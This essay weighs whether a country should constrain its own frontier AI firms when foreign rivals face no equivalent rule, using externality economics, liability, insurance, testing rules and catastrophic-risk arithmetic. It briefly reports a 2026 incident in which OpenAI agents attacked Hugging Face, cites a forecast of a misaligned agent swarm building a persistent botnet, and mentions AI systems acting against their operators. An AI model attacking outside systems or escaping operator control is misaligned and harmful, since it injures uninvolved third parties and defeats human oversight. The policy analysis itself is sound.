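# Regulating AI firms for externalities and catastrophic risk when foreign competitors are unregulated

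## The argument, the objection and the terms of the dispute

A country can make its own artificial intelligence (AI) companies test, delay or withhold a model, but it cannot make companies in a rival country do the same. Whether it should regulate its own companies anyway is a question of safety regulation, trade and national security, and in the autumn of 2026 it became one of the main disputes in American AI policy. The dispute concerns the few companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable models of their time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American, and the foreign competitors that American politicians worry about are Chinese. The European Union and the United Kingdom face the same question, but their foreign competitors include American companies.

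A proposal from November 2026 would require a company that had trained a more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Suppose Congress enacts this and China does not. During the wait, testers might discover that the model attacks computers it was not told to attack, and the company could fix the fault before the next model inherits it. Meanwhile, a Chinese company would have up to three months in which its American rival's development was slowed. It might use that time to catch up, or it might build a model with the same fault.

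"Unregulated" is shorthand for foreign competitors that face no equivalent of the particular rule under discussion. They may still face other rules. China, for example, does regulate its AI companies. *Regulate or Compete?*, a Navigating AI Risks essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, mentions compulsory security assessments for recommendation algorithms and draft limits on what chatbots may produce.

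An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on third parties and that the price does not reflect. If a criminal subscribes to a model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, the subscription fee does not reflect the harm to patients. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large, and often irreversible, that no firm could compensate for it. A model that could help someone release a pandemic virus would create such a risk. The distinction matters because a court can order a company to pay for the hospital's losses, but a company that contributed to millions of deaths would go bankrupt long before it had paid for them.

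A constraint is any binding rule that makes a firm spend, disclose, test, delay or stop. It is unilateral when one jurisdiction imposes it and competing jurisdictions have no equivalent, as with an American waiting period with no Chinese counterpart. Its competitive cost is what the country loses because its constrained firms fall behind unconstrained ones. The firms' own losses are separate. If a safety test delays OpenAI and a customer goes to Google, OpenAI loses a sale but the United States loses almost nothing. The country does lose something if the customer goes to the Chinese company Moonshot AI instead.

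### The argument in four premises

The case for acting alone needs all of the following to be true:

1. AI firms impose large costs or risks on other people and do not pay for them.
2. Left alone, the firms take too little care.
3. A domestic rule would reduce the harm, and growth in harmful activity abroad would not cancel the reduction.
4. What remains of the reduction outweighs the competitive cost.

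Premises 1 and 2 are the usual grounds for any safety law, and they would matter just as much if no other country existed. The autumn debate was set off by an example of premise 1. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could, in 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He acknowledges that the July attack itself did minimal economic damage.

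Amodei gives evidence both for and against premise 2. He blames commercial competition for a race to the bottom on safety. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes a "race to the top", in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. If this pressure were strong enough, premise 2 would be false and a law would add little. Amodei does not think it is. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

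Foreign competition enters with premises 3 and 4, and a single inequality can express both. Let H be the expected harm from domestic firms that the rule averts, counting a catastrophe as its size multiplied by its probability. Let L be the leakage rate, the share of that reduction that growth of the harmful activity abroad cancels. Let C be the competitive cost. The constraint is worth having if

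(1 − L) × H > C.

Ordinary compliance costs also belong on the right-hand side, though they would be there even without a foreign rival. If L equals 1, no value of H can justify the rule. If L is small, whether the rule is justified depends on how C compares with H, and both are hard to estimate for catastrophic risks.

### Three forms of the objection

A critic can accept that AI firms are dangerous and careless and still reject a unilateral constraint by denying premise 3 or premise 4. "China will get ahead" may mean any of three such denials, which depend on different facts.

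One is that customers, investors and engineers go to firms that the rule does not bind, and the country forgoes income, jobs and tax. This raises C, so it bears on premise 4. Substitutes exist. Kumari (2026), citing *Fortune*, reports in *AI slow down* that DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens have been experimenting with Chinese models, some of which can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks that one measurement firm tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. These companies started experimenting without any new American constraint, however, so we cannot tell from these figures how many more customers a constraint would drive away.

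Another concerns premise 3 and is about harm moving abroad. When a polluting factory relocates, much of its smoke goes with it, but someone can download a dangerous model in one country and use it against a hospital in another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has expressed a similar worry. El Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة* summarizes an Axios interview in which he warned of models with 80 or 90 percent of American capabilities and no safeguards, available anywhere in the world. This counts against an American rule only if the rule causes such models to appear or spread. A Chinese model that would have come out anyway is a reason for worry, but it doesn't cancel any of the reduction that the rule achieves.

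The third form, the loss of strategic advantage, also concerns premise 4, but the loss is mainly of military and political power rather than money. Anthropic holds a version of this view. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, the company argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. This form is the hardest to weigh because it puts a possible catastrophe on both sides of the inequality. A large H alone will not persuade a critic who thinks it would be a disaster for an authoritarian state to have the best AI.

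The objection is older than the dispute over frontier models. Navigating AI Risks traces it through several earlier policy disputes. At a hearing on privacy, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that American companies needed room to innovate in areas like facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese ones. In 2021, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Apple warned that antitrust bills would undermine American technological leadership. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, used China as a reason to put off AI rules until something bad had happened. The speakers' interests do not refute the claim, but it needs separate proof for each kind of law, because privacy, antitrust and AI rules differ so much in what they cost.

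### From disclosure to a halt

Constraints on AI vary just as widely. The lightest require a company to publish or file an assessment of its models' risks. Stricter ones require testing by a government agency or a licensed third party, or place outside evaluators inside the company with an employee's access. Others impose a delay, such as the 60-to-90-day wait, or let the government block training or deployment when capabilities have passed a threshold and safeguards have not kept up. Amodei's November proposal includes all of these. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further by permanently outlawing "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

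The objection is weak against light regulation, such as a duty to report. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of AI safety advocates' concrete demands on the race at "maybe 1-2%", against a tenfold American advantage in compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run models. This is a blogger's rough estimate, but it would have to be far too low for a reporting duty to give China the lead. The objection is strongest against a lasting unilateral halt, because a country that stops will eventually lose any lead, but few people defend such a halt. The same post points out that most advocates of a pause want a mutual one, and that the campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would sign.

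The burden a rule places on a company is a poor guide to how much of its lead the country loses. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares limits on development inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research, with delays in releasing finished models. In its analysis, input limits would shrink the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it. Release delays might hardly shrink it, because Chinese companies learn from the American models they can access and would have fewer recent ones to learn from. A six-month delay, which sounds severe, could therefore do less competitive damage than a compute cap that the public never notices.

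### One firm, one state, one country

The same dispute arises at three levels. One is the single firm, which can hold back while its competitors carry on. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, and InfoCom reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and plans to test a voluntary 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, as saying, "No company will actually slow down." Anthropic's delay of about six weeks is a small counterexample, though it rests on the company's own account.

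A single American state can also constrain firms while other states do not. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that limits states' ability to regulate AI and sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge their laws, with an exception for child protection, as Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* reports. That July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against freezing state AI laws for ten years. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

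Lost business and displaced harm can occur at all three levels. Strategic loss occurs mostly between countries, because nobody's security suffers if Anthropic falls behind OpenAI, or California behind Texas, unless the rule slows the whole American industry. Congress can solve the problem of competition at home by putting every American company under one rule and overriding state laws. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so they can either make an agreement or each decide alone what to do.

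### Positions in the autumn of 2026

Amodei's first essay, published on September 12, called for slowing capability gains through embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not call for a stop to training, and Kumari notes that he would keep any slowing within the lead that American companies hold over China. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the essay, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier".

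Trump rejected the idea within a day or so. He said that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there, and that "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN on September 13 that China would overtake the country if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that two days later he ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge, with "serious national security implications", and said that the companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium. Johnson's argument against one applies only to the strictest constraints, though his CNN remark also covers milder ones. In saying that companies could regulate themselves, he rejected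 premise 2, which has nothing to do with China.

Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that it "does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. But FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he also called holding AI companies liable for what they build the best safeguard, and urged Congress to refuse them any exemption. According to FedScoop, he was objecting to Amodei's request for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations between companies, and to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill limiting liability for harm. Liability is the textbook way to make a firm pay for an externality, though it works poorly for harms that exceed what the firm owns. Bessent therefore seems to accept premise 1 and to differ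 over the remedy.

China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI. Chinese commentators in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, saw little difference between the two American camps. Ma saw the talk of slowing down as a way to keep competitors from closing the gap. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned that worry about China was pushing safety aside in Washington and making common rules harder to build. Neither article contains an offer to match an American slowdown, and Ma told Chen that the United States would not constrain China's progress.

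By December some of this had shifted. Trump had settled on a voluntary accord with technology companies that relies on independent auditors, and had rejected new federal regulation. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he said that superintelligence, his administration's term for AI, had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of it in any form, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In the Axios interview, Bessent called warnings of existential risk exaggerated and said that the Chinese must not get ahead. He also described a planned system for the United States and China to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

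In his second essay, of November 30, Amodei moved from proposing voluntary steps to calling for binding legislation. He still rejects a halt because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also proposed that companies remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules, which resolves much of his disagreement with Bessent. Johnson's view will soon matter less because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), although Trump can veto what they pass.

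## Costs that AI firms impose on others

Suppose an AI company can earn 100 by releasing a model, but criminals will use the model to break into computers, costing outsiders 150. An extra round of testing and repair would cost the company 20 and prevent all of the harm. The company can release the model as it is, test and repair it before release, or not release it.

| | Company | Outsiders | Total |
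|---|---|---|---|
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without the precaution | 100 | −150 | −50 |
| Release with the precaution | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The company profits most by releasing without the precaution, even though that is the only option that makes society poorer. It need not be malicious or ignorant to choose this. The precaution would cost it 20 and save it nothing, because the 150 in harm it prevents would fall on other people. Economists call the cost a firm itself bears from an activity its private cost. The social cost also includes costs to others, here the 150.

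*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the case for correcting such gaps to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote about factory smoke in 1920 and proposed taxes as a remedy. With a tax equal to the harm, the company would lose 50 on the careless release but still earn 80 on the careful one. The tax has to fall on the harm rather than the release, because a flat charge of 150 per model would also hit the careful company and prevent a release worth 80 to society.

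Liability works the same way if the outsiders can sue for the full 150. A direct safety rule also gets to 80 by ordering the company to take the precaution, but the government must know that the precaution exists and works. If the company later finds an equally good precaution that costs 5, it can switch under a tax or liability but not under a rule that names the old one.

The outsiders could also solve the problem without the government by offering the company 50 to take the precaution, which would leave both sides better off. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that bargains like this can deal with an externality if it is clear who holds which rights and bargaining is easy. Two neighbors can bargain easily, but the people whose computers will be attacked next year with the help of a model do not yet know that they will be victims, so they cannot make an offer.

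### Which harms are external

Some of the harm from AI falls on the developer's own customers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) separates this from external harm because customers who expect a product to hurt them will pay less for it, so the developer bears the loss. If customers misjudge the danger, the price does not fall and the government may have reason to protect them, but as a matter of consumer protection rather than harm to outsiders.

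Misuse, break-ins and loss of control create external costs because they can harm people who took no part in the sale of the model. When a criminal uses a model to rob someone, the seller and the criminal both gain, and the victim bears the loss. The criminal is to blame, but the economic question is whether the developer could have prevented the crime for less than the crime cost. Loss of control may involve no criminal, because an AI system acting against its operators' intentions can harm people whom neither the developer nor the user meant to harm.

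In a documented example from July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. Any cost of investigating and repairing the damage fell first on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to bear the risk. As Amodei concedes, the damage was small, so the attack is good evidence that the externality exists but not of how large it could become.

Other harms are disputed. AEP Ohio, an electricity utility, told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers, the buildings that house AI companies' computers. If bills rise only because more buyers want the same electricity, households lose roughly what power producers gain. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and it happens in every market. The case is different if a utility builds capacity for data centers, the expected demand does not arrive, and the regulator lets the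 utility recover the money from households. According to Faivre and Cen, Ohio responded by requiring large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This shifts the cost back to the companies that caused it without restricting AI development.

### Automation and lost demand

Job losses are harder to classify as externalities. A worker replaced by software loses income, but customers may get lower prices, and firms have always been free to produce with fewer people. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) attributes the externality to the loss of the worker's spending, which was revenue for other firms.

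The model has N identical firms in one industry. In its illustrative proportions, a task costs 100 in wages or 30 with AI, so automating it saves s = 70. The displaced worker replaces 30 percent of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the missing 70 on the industry's products, so industry revenue falls by ℓ = 35. If the industry has seven firms, the one that automates loses 5 of the 35 and its six rivals lose the other 30.

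Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. A firm stops automating when it has automated a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, but the share that would maximize the firms' joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k. If k is 100, the firms automate 65 percent of their tasks when 35 percent would be best. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent because it would bear the entire loss of 35 per automated task. The seven firms would also stop there if each had to pay a tax of 30 per automated task. A voluntary pact would not hold, because each firm earns more by automating beyond 35 percent, whatever the others do.

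In ordinary price competition, which nobody should want to tax away, a firm that cuts its costs and undercuts a rival takes the rival's sales, and its customers pay less. In the model, by contrast, all seven firms lose revenue although no customer has moved from one to another.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, output is fixed, so when layoffs reduce spending, the price falls and the same goods are still sold. Buyers gain from the lower price, but the model leaves this gain out because it measures welfare as the sum of wages and profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar omission in the version where AI raises output. Lost demand becomes a real social loss if it leaves people idle or goods unmade, which depends on how quickly workers find new jobs. If the new jobs pay better than the old ones, the effect reverses and firms automate too little. Past layoffs have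 usually left workers with large, lasting losses, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which the effect they describe would show up as falling profits.

The externality from replacing staff with AI comes mainly from banks, retailers and software companies, and only incidentally from the companies that train frontier models. It might therefore justify a tax on automation, but it offers little support for a rule about testing models before release.

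### Whether customers and reputation are enough

Speaker Johnson's view that AI companies can regulate themselves holds for some kinds of harm, because carelessness already costs the companies enough to deter it. A chatbot that invents facts annoys paying customers, and a company that fixed the fault would win business from its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls these harms product accidents and expects competition to produce a good deal of investment in preventing them without help from the law.

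Trout does not expect this for rare catastrophes. A customer cannot see whether a company has cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and would have little reason to pay for the improvement if most of the victims would be other people. Reducing the risk also costs money now, when start-ups are under pressure to grow. Trout cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, which are anecdotal but consistent with the theory.

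Concern for their reputations still gives companies some reason to be careful. A disaster could provoke a backlash against AI like the one against American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no company wants to be responsible for that. But the backlash would hurt the whole industry, so the careless company would bear only part of the damage. The pressure from recruits that Amodei describes, and Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run, suggest that companies will take some care without being required to. Premise 2 would be false only if they took nearly all the care worth taking, including care against accidents that none of them has yet had.

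### Where liability falls short

In the opening example, full liability gave the company the right incentive, but it may not when the harm is uncertain. Suppose the release has a 1 percent chance of costing outsiders 15,000, rather than a certain cost of 150. The expected harm is still 150 and the precaution still costs 20. But if the company's assets are worth 1,000, it can lose at most 1,000 in court, so its expected liability is only 10 and it skips the precaution. Its assets would have to exceed 2,000 for the threat of a lawsuit to make the precaution worthwhile.

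Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed in the 1980s why such defendants take less care. He also argued that liability works better than safety regulation where firms understand their risks better than the government does, and that it costs less to administer because courts act only after someone has been hurt. In his account, regulation works better where firms could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a suit. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, because developers know more about their models than any agency does, but they could not pay for the worst harms, which would also be hard to trace.

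Liability depends as much on whether victims can trace harm to a company as on whether the company can pay. If victims can prove which model harmed them in only one case in ten, a company with ample funds expects to pay 15 instead of 150, so it again chooses not to spend the 20. Trout thinks courts would be unlikely to hold developers liable for many harms that arise when several companies' agents interact, because nobody could show whose agent caused which harm.

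Some harms have no obvious claimant. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to bring a case. Guerreiro and colleagues list political polarization and weakened democracies among AI's possible external effects. These effects might leave millions of people each slightly worse off, but none of them could prove a loss worth suing over.

How many AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a liability of $20 billion. Mistral and Cohere, two smaller developers, probably could not, and OpenAI's survival would have depended on whether its investors put in more money. His conclusions about individual start-ups go out of date quickly, because his figures are from 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was growing several-fold within two years. But the botnet that Amodei fears would do damage comparable to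 the entire net assets of the largest companies.

### Insurance for frontier AI

Compulsory insurance is one way to give a company a reason to prevent harm it could not afford to pay for. Suppose the law required the company with assets of 1,000 to carry cover for the full 15,000. An insurer would have to charge at least 150 if the company took no precaution but could charge almost nothing if it did, so the company would spend the 20 on the precaution to get the lower premium. Insurers can also inspect their customers, refuse to cover careless ones and pay for safety research.

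AI companies already have insurance that probably covers most of the small accidents so far. It almost certainly excludes warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures, and it caps the payout for any one event. Trout therefore proposes a mandate that would cover only catastrophes. A single specialized insurer would serve the few leading developers, ideally as a mutual, which its policyholders own together. The law would forbid a company to meet the requirement through an insurer set up only for itself, because the company would still bear the risk.

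The proposal is limited by what insurers will cover. The most commercial cover that a company can buy appears to be about $20 billion, and nobody sells insurance against human extinction. Trout hopes that measures against insurable disasters would also make uninsurable ones less likely, but this is plausible only to the extent that both have the same causes. Elsewhere he has suggested that the government could insure what the market will not and charge according to the risk, which would amount to a Pigouvian tax. Insurers also have a mixed record as private regulators. Some have enforced safety codes, while others have underpriced risks to win business or taught customers to meet requirements on paper without reducing risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

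He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident, because they believe they are in a race that will decide humanity's future. This weakens his own side's case. If he is right, taxes and liability will also influence them less than the arithmetic implies, which is an argument for rules on what a company must do before it releases a model.

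### Testing before release

Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar recommendation using a different model. In it, a single developer chooses how far to go beyond existing technology, and the further it goes, the less anyone knows about the harm to others. The developer can release the product to everyone at once, or try it on a small group first and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it.

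The developer lives in the same society as everyone else and suffers its own share of any harm. That is the only share it counts. In a population of N households plus the developer, the two rules for releasing a product are

developer: benefit per user ≥ harm per person

society: benefit per user ≥ (N + 1) × harm per person,

where "harm per person" is what one more user inflicts on each member of the population. With 999 households and a benefit of 1,000 per user, society wants the product released only if this harm is 1 or less. The developer will release it at anything up to 1,000.

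The developer and society agree below 1 and above 1,000, so a law that bans only the most dangerous products will mostly ban products that nobody would have sold. They disagree in the wide range between, where the developer releases products that society would rather test first or withdraw after seeing the results.

A tax on realized harm would fix this if the developer could always pay it, but limited liability caps what the developer can be made to pay. A tax on expected harm avoids that problem because the developer pays before any harm occurs, but the developer and the regulator may disagree about how much harm to expect. A developer that is more optimistic than the regulator needs a higher tax to make it behave properly, so it has an incentive to pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that such taxes are unworkable for AI and prefer mandatory testing followed by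 a decision on approval, similar to how governments treat new drugs.

They call this second-best because a developer that does not pay for the remaining harm may still build something riskier than society would choose, and the regulator cannot credibly threaten to reject a product that is worth having once it exists. Approval also needs a government that can judge the product. They cite a 2024 count of large-scale models in which industry had built 71 on its own and governments had built 2.

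A rule requiring tests before release could raise the level of innovation worth attempting. In one numerical example, the unregulated developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6 and releases immediately. A planner who had to release immediately would choose 0.16, but a planner who can test first chooses 10.7, because they can try something ambitious and withdraw it if it fails. The example assumes that the test completely reveals the external harm, which no test of a frontier model does.

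Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more skeptical of restricting technologies in advance. He argues that liability after the fact often works better, because people learn whether a technology is harmful mainly by using it. Chlorofluorocarbons and leaded petrol were in wide use before governments understood the damage and forced a switch. In his model, society learns more about the harm when a technology is used more in the first period, so a ban also prevents that learning.

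The disagreement depends largely on the size of the harm. In the main case that Gans studies, the harm is no more than twice the value of a single step of technical improvement, and firms can change technologies in the next period. These assumptions fit a faulty or polluting product, but not an escaped pathogen or an AI system that nobody can switch off, where society learns too late and the defendant cannot pay. Liability should have the larger role for the first kind of harm and prior testing for the second, though how to value extreme harms is still unsettled.

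### Benefits that firms do not capture

Externalities can also be benefits. Pigou's examples included knowledge that spreads from one firm to others, and AI companies produce a lot of it. Gans models this by assuming that a developer can sell each improvement for only one period, after which everyone has it for free. Users also gain when an AI model is worth more to them than they pay for it. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude that gain by assuming that the developer can charge users the full value of the product, so their model cannot represent an industry that is too small because developers capture too little of the benefit they create.

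If the release in the opening example also gives users 60 more than they pay and gives other researchers ideas worth 40, the careless release is worth 50 to society instead of −50, and the careful one 180 instead of 80. The difference is still 130. Benefits that the firm doesn't capture are a reason to have more AI research and use, perhaps with a subsidy, but they don't justify skipping a cheap precaution.

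The wider benefits matter much more when the regulator stops a release altogether. In the original example, a ban was worth 0 and a careless release −50, so the ban was better. Including the wider benefits raises the value of the careless release to 50, which makes the ban worse. A regulator that can only stop a release therefore needs a good estimate of these benefits, while one that can require a cheap precaution hardly needs to know their size. Delays are an intermediate case, because users and other researchers have to wait along with the company.

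Safety research also benefits companies that did not pay for it. If one company works out how to keep its agents from attacking outside systems, its competitors can copy the method, so each company has less reason to fund the research. Trout counts this among the main reasons the industry does too little safety research. This positive externality is an argument for public funding of safety work, in addition to any regulation.

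### Harms that stay at home and harms that travel

The costs of data centers are mostly local. Nearby households pay higher utility bills, which a state utility commission can address. Layoffs reduce wages and spending mainly in the country where they occur. Computer intrusions, engineered pathogens and uncontrolled AI systems can reach any country, wherever the developer is. Guerreiro and colleagues work out their rules for a single country, and note that harm to other countries generally calls for international cooperation.

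This affects H in the previous section's inequality even before any activity moves abroad, because a government has to decide whose harm to count. Suppose that 140 of the 150 in the opening example falls on foreigners. A government that cares only about its own residents counts a harm of only 10, and will not order a precaution that costs 20. It is then acting like a careless firm, which harms others because it does not have to pay for the damage. Such a government would still gain by acting alone if more than 20 of the 150, or about 13 percent, fell on its own residents. If the harm were a hundred times as large and the precaution cost the same, a domestic share of just over 0.13 percent would be enough.

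## What a small probability of catastrophe is worth avoiding

An unlikely catastrophe can still make up most of the expected harm that a safety rule averts. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion carries the same expected loss as losing $1 billion for certain. Nobody can correct a catastrophe afterward, unlike the use of leaded petrol.

Suppose a new technology would bring benefits of 10 a year for 20 years, but there is a 5 percent chance that it also does harm of 30 a year. A year of waiting would show whether it is harmful. The expected value of each choice depends on whether the harm ends when people stop using the technology:

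| | Harm ends when use ends | Harm continues for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 189 | 170 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 180.5 | 180.5 |

Waiting always loses the first year's benefit. For the same probability and yearly damage, starting now is better if the harm is reversible, because society can stop after one bad year, but waiting is better if the harm is permanent. Waiting is only worthwhile if people learn something in the meantime, since a year in which nobody studies the technology would lose a benefit of 10 and gain nothing.

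### A price for a 1 percent risk of death

American agencies weigh risks to life against monetary costs using the value of a statistical life, which they put at about $10 million. The figure reflects what people pay to avoid small risks, not what anyone would accept for certain death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they spend $10 million and save one life on average.

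*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American economic output per person, which is about $85,000, but it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. If the disaster would come within 10 to 20 years, spreading the payment over that time brings it to 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

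The same arithmetic gives H, the expected harm that a rule averts. A testing rule that lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion in total, counting only Americans now alive.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The comparison shows only that a rich country has accepted costs on this scale to avoid deaths, and Jones does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

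### How much spending the risk justifies

The $100,000 is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk. How much a society should really spend depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

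| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend can also be zero. Jones's approximate test multiplies the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of the removable risk measured in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile only if the product exceeds 1. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If only a tenth of the risk were removable instead of half, the product would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing.

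Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford interview with Jones, reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

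Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety work removes, and Jones chose the ranges himself, so these proportions partly reflect his choices. For a regulation, the unknown is how much testing or delay lowers the risk. A critic who thinks tests cannot detect a dangerous model can therefore accept the 1 percent figure and still reject a testing rule.

### Estimates of the probability

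There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the chance of one, and expert estimates vary enormously. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects many of these estimates. "p(doom)" is researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. The table also includes Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites.

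| Source of the estimate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | over 95% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10–20% |
| AI researchers in the survey, median | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | about 3% by 2100 |
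| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | under 0.01% |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same line of research, yet Hinton's estimate is at least 5,000 times LeCun's. The figures are not all answers to the same question, and they do not all cover the same period. Those for named people and the superforecasters come from a list kept by the campaign group Pause AI. All these estimates are best read as opinions about an unprecedented event.

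Imposing billions of dollars in costs to reduce the risk relies on a guess about its probability, but so does doing nothing, which assumes the risk is too small to matter. A government can instead ask how high the probability must be before action is worthwhile. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.3 percent over the next decade. Whether the true figure is 5 or 50 percent affects only how much to spend. LeCun's estimate is far below the threshold. The superforecasters' estimate is slightly above it, but estimates of this kind usually cover the whole century, so their figure for the next decade is probably below it too.

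A high estimate of the probability of catastrophe doesn't always favor more safety spending. Someone who believes that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and that no research can prevent it, would put the share of the risk that spending can remove near zero. They would instead want nobody to build the technology.

### When tiny probabilities dominate

Another objection is that this reasoning could justify any sacrifice. Suppose 100 trillion people might live in the future, and someone claims that a new product has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction. The expected loss is 100,000 lives. If each life is valued at $10 million, the reasoning justifies spending up to $1 trillion to prevent that loss, even though nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from no risk.

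Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept part of this objection. They argue that the case from future generations would require governments to reduce extinction risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, which a democracy cannot adopt as policy. But they also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Even if we count only people now alive, avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth one cent per person. Jones's baseline also ignores future generations, and its optimal spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent. His conclusion therefore depends on the risk being higher than that, though still small.

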